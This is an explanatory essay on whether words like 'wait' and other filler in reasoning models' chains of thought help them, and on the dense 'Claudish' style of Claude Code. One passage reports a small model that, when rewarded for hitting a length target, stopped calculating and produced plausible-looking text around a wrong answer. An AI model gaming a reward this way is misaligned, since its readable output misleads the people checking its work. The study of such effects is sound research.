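"Wait" is more likely to be useful than a dot, because it can prompt the model to recheck its work. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested whether reasoning models need the word. Without retraining the models, they lowered the scores of tokens matching 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "check" and "maybe", so that the models would almost never choose them. The table gives their results on three mathematics competitions.

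| Model | Competition | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, words banned | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | −30% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | −16% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | −28% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | −26% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
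| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 96.7% | −13% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |

The models wrote 13% to 31% less, while accuracy rose in five comparisons and fell in four. Most of the differences in accuracy are small. An AIME set has 30 problems, so over five runs a gap of two percentage points is three answers out of 150.

Accuracy may have held up partly because of a length limit. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model reached 32,768 tokens before finishing its reasoning. The models normally averaged 13,000 to 16,000 tokens on the AIME problems, so some attempts probably hit the limit, and shorter reasoning would have let a few of them finish with a correct answer. That gain could hide a loss of accuracy from the missing words.

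The ban also removed words without removing the checking that usually follows them. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected an invalid solution to an equation. This suggests that models can check their work without writing "wait", but it doesn't show that checking is unnecessary. Reasoning as a whole was clearly useful. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 46.7% when the researchers gave QwQ-32B a prompt meant to make it skip reasoning and a tighter length limit.

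The words seem to have mattered more in problems with images. Two models that reason about pictures did worse in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.3 percentage points. The largest loss came on the test where the ban shortened the reasoning most, by 60%. Wang and colleagues describe the losses as modest and conclude that reinforcement learning fails to teach models when reflection is necessary. The results fit that conclusion, but a word a model overuses can still be useful sometimes.

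### Before and after the answer appears

A "wait" may matter more early in a chain of thought than late. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning at successive points and measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer if it had to answer there. The probability often rose in one jump instead of gradually. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink", which typically begins "Wait, but actually", and one after it a "recall", which typically begins "Wait, but let me double-check".

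Even the recalls may be useful, although the model could already have answered correctly and they resemble the "theater" that Parekh and Goyal tried to penalise. The researchers knew which answer was correct, but the model didn't. Suppose a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, and a check repairs half of the wrong ones. Checking raises accuracy to 95%, even though it changes nothing in 95 cases out of 100. A reader who looked only at the successes would find almost every check redundant, but a model that dropped them all would lose five percentage points of accuracy.

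Hwang and colleagues also compared two models built on the same base and trained on reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. R1-32B learned from about 800,000 examples and s1.1-32B from about 1,000. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but a rethink by R1-32B was about four times as likely to come shortly before a large rise in the probability of the correct answer. The smaller training set seems to have been less effective at teaching when to use the word than at teaching the word itself. Even if a phrase was useful to the model that first wrote it, it can apparently lose some of its computational function when another model copies it.

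When the team banned groups of words, the results seemed to conflict with the earlier experiment. Banning the words most associated with wrong answers lowered R1-32B's average accuracy across two mathematics tests and one science test from 81.0% to 77.3%. QwQ-32B's average fell from 74.7% to 70.1%, while s1.1-32B's rose from 70.2% to 71.2%. Wang and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, among other models, could do without "wait".

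The lists of words probably explain much of the difference. For R1-32B, the words associated with wrong answers were "wait", "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if". For QwQ-32B they were "this", "if", "in", "the" and "alternatively"; "wait" was not on the list. A model that can't write "if" may have trouble considering cases, so its lower score is weak evidence of whether it needs "wait".

At the start of a paragraph, R1-32B gave "wait" an average probability of 25.8% in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 15.4% in reasoning that ended in a right one. Difficult problems could produce both the word and the mistake, because a model that is making no progress has more reason to reconsider. Hwang and colleagues call their analysis correlational and say that a causal test would have to intervene on individual uses of "wait".

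### Steps that don't affect the answer

A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whole reasoning steps. According to Quanta Magazine, it found that 30% to 60% of the steps in leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half of the steps barely reduced performance. A reader can't rely on the text to show which steps produced the answer, and Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, urged caution in reviewing chains of thought.

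A step that has little effect on its own can still belong to a set of steps the model needs. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 408, then confirms the result by a second method. If a researcher deletes either calculation, the other still gives 408. Tested one at a time, both seem to contribute nothing, but the model may fail if both are deleted. Removing many steps together, as in the study, is a better test of how much text a model can do without, though it doesn't identify which words had no effect.

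A step's usefulness is also weak evidence that the phrase introducing it helped. "Let me verify this" might introduce a calculation that catches an error, but the model might have done the same calculation after "Now". To test the phrase's own effect, a researcher would have to change it while leaving the model free to continue with the calculation.

### Nonsense that goes with right answers

Some reasoning text looks emptier than any stock phrase. In 2025, a researcher gave 14 models difficult science questions and scored how readable their chains of thought were. Of the ten reasoning models, all but the Claude models sometimes wrote passages of stray words, mixed languages and broken sentences, then returned to readable prose for the final answer. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek used to build R1, almost never wrote this way, which suggests that reinforcement learning is the source.

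To test whether the unreadable text helped, the researcher cut off QwQ's reasoning where it became unreadable and made the model answer from what was left. Wrong answers increased by 36%, so 50 wrong answers would become 68. But across 100 answers to each question, readability had almost no relation to success, with an average correlation of about 0.06.

Both results can be true. The model may have made progress during the unreadable passages, but no more than it would have made in plain English. In that case, the benefit came from the extra text rather than its strangeness. The post discussing the results suggests that the odd tokens might be a kind of vestigial reasoning that still helps by giving the model more passes, much as the dots do.

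The cut was also a rough test of whether the unreadable text helped the model. That text tended to come late in the reasoning, and the cut removed everything from where it began, including any readable text that followed. The model therefore lost the end of its working, where it would often have settled on an answer. Cutting readable reasoning of the same length at a similar point might have caused just as many errors.

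*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes experiments that deliberately produced nonsense. The researchers used GRPO to train small models, mainly on school mathematics problems, and raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. Sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 1.5, a token that was a million times less likely than another becomes only 10,000 times less likely. A model has many thousands of unlikely tokens to choose from, so it ends up sampling some of them.

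With a temperature of 1.5 and a small bonus for unpredictable text, accuracy held steady or rose while the models wrote more and more strange tokens. In one answer, about how many weeks of babysitting would pay for a phone, scraps of code and text in several alphabets interrupted the working, but the sums were complete and correct. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to ignore the nonsense. Training gives every token in a right answer the same credit, so it would have reinforced the scraps along with the sums.

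Some tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", became common in several separate runs. The same words would be unlikely to recur by chance, so something in the starting model probably made them more likely. The readable sums are good evidence that the nonsense didn't secretly encode the calculation. They are weaker evidence that it did nothing, since dots can help a model without encoding anything. The findings are also limited, according to the write-up, because the models were small and some of the training conditions were unrealistic.

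The same project produced the opposite case, in which readable sentences didn't help the model solve the problem. The researchers rewarded a model for keeping its answers close to 50 tokens. By the end of training, it had mostly stopped calculating and was adjusting its text to the target length. When asked how far ahead a runner finished, it wrote that the speeds were known and that the difference in times was known, then repeated a wrong answer. Anyone skimming for odd words would have accepted this text and flagged the babysitting answer, which was correct.

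### Why deletion tests can mislead

When accuracy falls after a deletion, the missing text may have been useful, or the model may be doing worse because the input is unlike anything in its training. A model that always wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering was never trained to answer from half of them. The dispute over the loan-application experiment was about the same ambiguity.

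A comparison can help separate the effect of losing particular sentences from the effect of disrupting the text. Suppose deleting every sentence that begins with "wait" lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, and deleting other sentences of the same length from similar places lowers it to 75%. Five of the eight lost points could come from disruption in general, and the other three might come from losing the "wait" sentences in particular. The comparison works only if the other sentences were unimportant, which is hard to know in advance.

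Banning a word while the model writes is less disruptive, because the model can adjust as it goes and the finished text stays coherent. But the model may write the same thing in other words, so unchanged accuracy shows only that the word is replaceable, not that it had no effect. Retraining the model without the word makes its absence normal, but the retrained model may solve problems in a new way, so its success wouldn't show whether the original model relied on the word.

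### Claudish

Coding agents have made the problem familiar to people who never read a chain of thought. Users call a style of English common in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as very short statements about complicated relationships, written in compact technical vocabulary such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". "The release is gated on the migration" means the release can't happen until the migration is done. Deng built a translator for the style and now catches himself using expressions like "byte-identical".

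Someone who knows the jargon can work out what these phrases mean, so they aren't empty. Deng suggests that Claude can draw on precise terms from more technical fields than any one person is likely to know. A term that is exact for a database engineer may therefore mean nothing to the designer who asked the question. According to Xataka's *Ha nacido el "Claudés"*, the style became much more noticeable with Claude Fable 5, and Deng thinks Codex is slowly starting to sound similar.

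The most specific explanation comes from an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic 工程师解释为何 Claude 写作变差*, a Chinese news report from September 2026. He says models after Opus 4.6 had more training on mathematics and code, and a lot of practice at writing technical explanations for other AI models. They learned a dense style that suits a reader with a huge working memory. He adds that the more of this training a model gets, the more its developers need to reward explanations that people find easy to read.

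If he is right, Claudish still serves its original purpose of informing the readers it developed for, and the trouble starts when a person reads it instead. This is a different kind of change in readers from people growing tired of a warm opening. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether a second model does a task better with instructions in Claudish than with a plain version of the same length. No results from such a test appear to be public, and the engineer's remarks are one employee's account without published measurements.

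A related explanation is pressure to be brief. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared AI writing with paraphrases and human texts. They found that leading models overuse several constructions that slow readers, including rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs ("gate the release"), and clauses that leave out "that" ("the file the agent changed"). The effects were smaller in essays and varied by model. The researchers think that training for mathematics, code and reasoning favours dense information over successful communication, according to *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026).

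They also fine-tuned a model under a length penalty as a proof of concept. That makes the explanation plausible, but it can't show that Anthropic's training applied the same pressure. The experiments with small models count mildly against the explanation. The researchers who ran them set length targets, hoping to produce compressed reasoning that was unreadable but still worked, but they found no good examples, and tight targets mostly led the models to guess.

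Some users suspect that wording from the model's private reasoning ends up in its messages. OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 Astra's answers can contain shorthand from its reasoning, which makes this credible for a rival model. Outsiders can't easily check it for Claude, because Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, doesn't publish raw chains of thought. Even if the same phrases appeared in both the reasoning and the messages, that wouldn't show which came first, because training on explanations for other models could have put them in both.

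Raters might also have liked the style. cmart (2026), in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, doubts this because centuries of competition for readers never made human writing more like Claude's. But raters choose between two short answers, while authors have to hold a reader for a whole book, so the two kinds of selection could favour different prose. The post is also mainly about Claude's short, punchy sentences, and what explains those might not explain dense jargon.

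Anthropic has tried more than one remedy. In August 2026, after complaints about Opus 5's prose, it added a "Concise" output style to Claude Code, according to The Daily Claude, an unofficial newsletter. Several users doubted that output styles would fix the problem. If Claudish comes from packing too much into too few words, asking for concision could make it worse. In September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said communicated more naturally than earlier models, according to Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite*. The engineer called its writing the most satisfying since Opus 4.6, though not better than that model's.

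Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* gives figures from Arena, which compared Opus 5.5's answers to users with the earlier model's. The average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.0, while the average answer grew from 453 words to 481, or from roughly 37 sentences to 48. One would expect this if Opus 5.5 spreads its information out more, but Arena's averages don't show whether the answers contained the same information.

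The marketing agency Graphite compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) found that Opus 5.5's word choice was closer to human writing than Opus 5's. Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* reports that the score for mannered prose, meaning metaphor and ornament in place of direct statement, fell from 16.75 for Opus 5 to 10.57 for Opus 5.5 on a 100-point scale. Human articles averaged 6.65. Claude Opus 5 scored the articles without knowing who wrote them, so the result depends on one Claude model's judgment of mannered prose.

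The number of expressions that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people fell only slightly, from 2,666 to 2,548. Em dashes almost disappeared, and "is genuinely" became much rarer, but "this matters" appeared 116 times as often as in human articles. Greg Druck, one of the researchers, says that developers remove the most obvious tics and others take their place. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a similar turnover in Claude Code, where users notice a phrase, complain about it, and see it vanish with the next model. In one famous complaint, from July 2025, a user had typed "Yes please" and got the reply "You're absolutely right!"

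Such quick turnover shows that a company can remove a phrase within one release, but not which change removed it. It is also weak evidence about Claudish, because Graphite studied articles and Arena studied chat answers. Neither counted phrases like "gated on" in the messages a coding agent writes after hours of work, where such phrases draw the most complaints from users.
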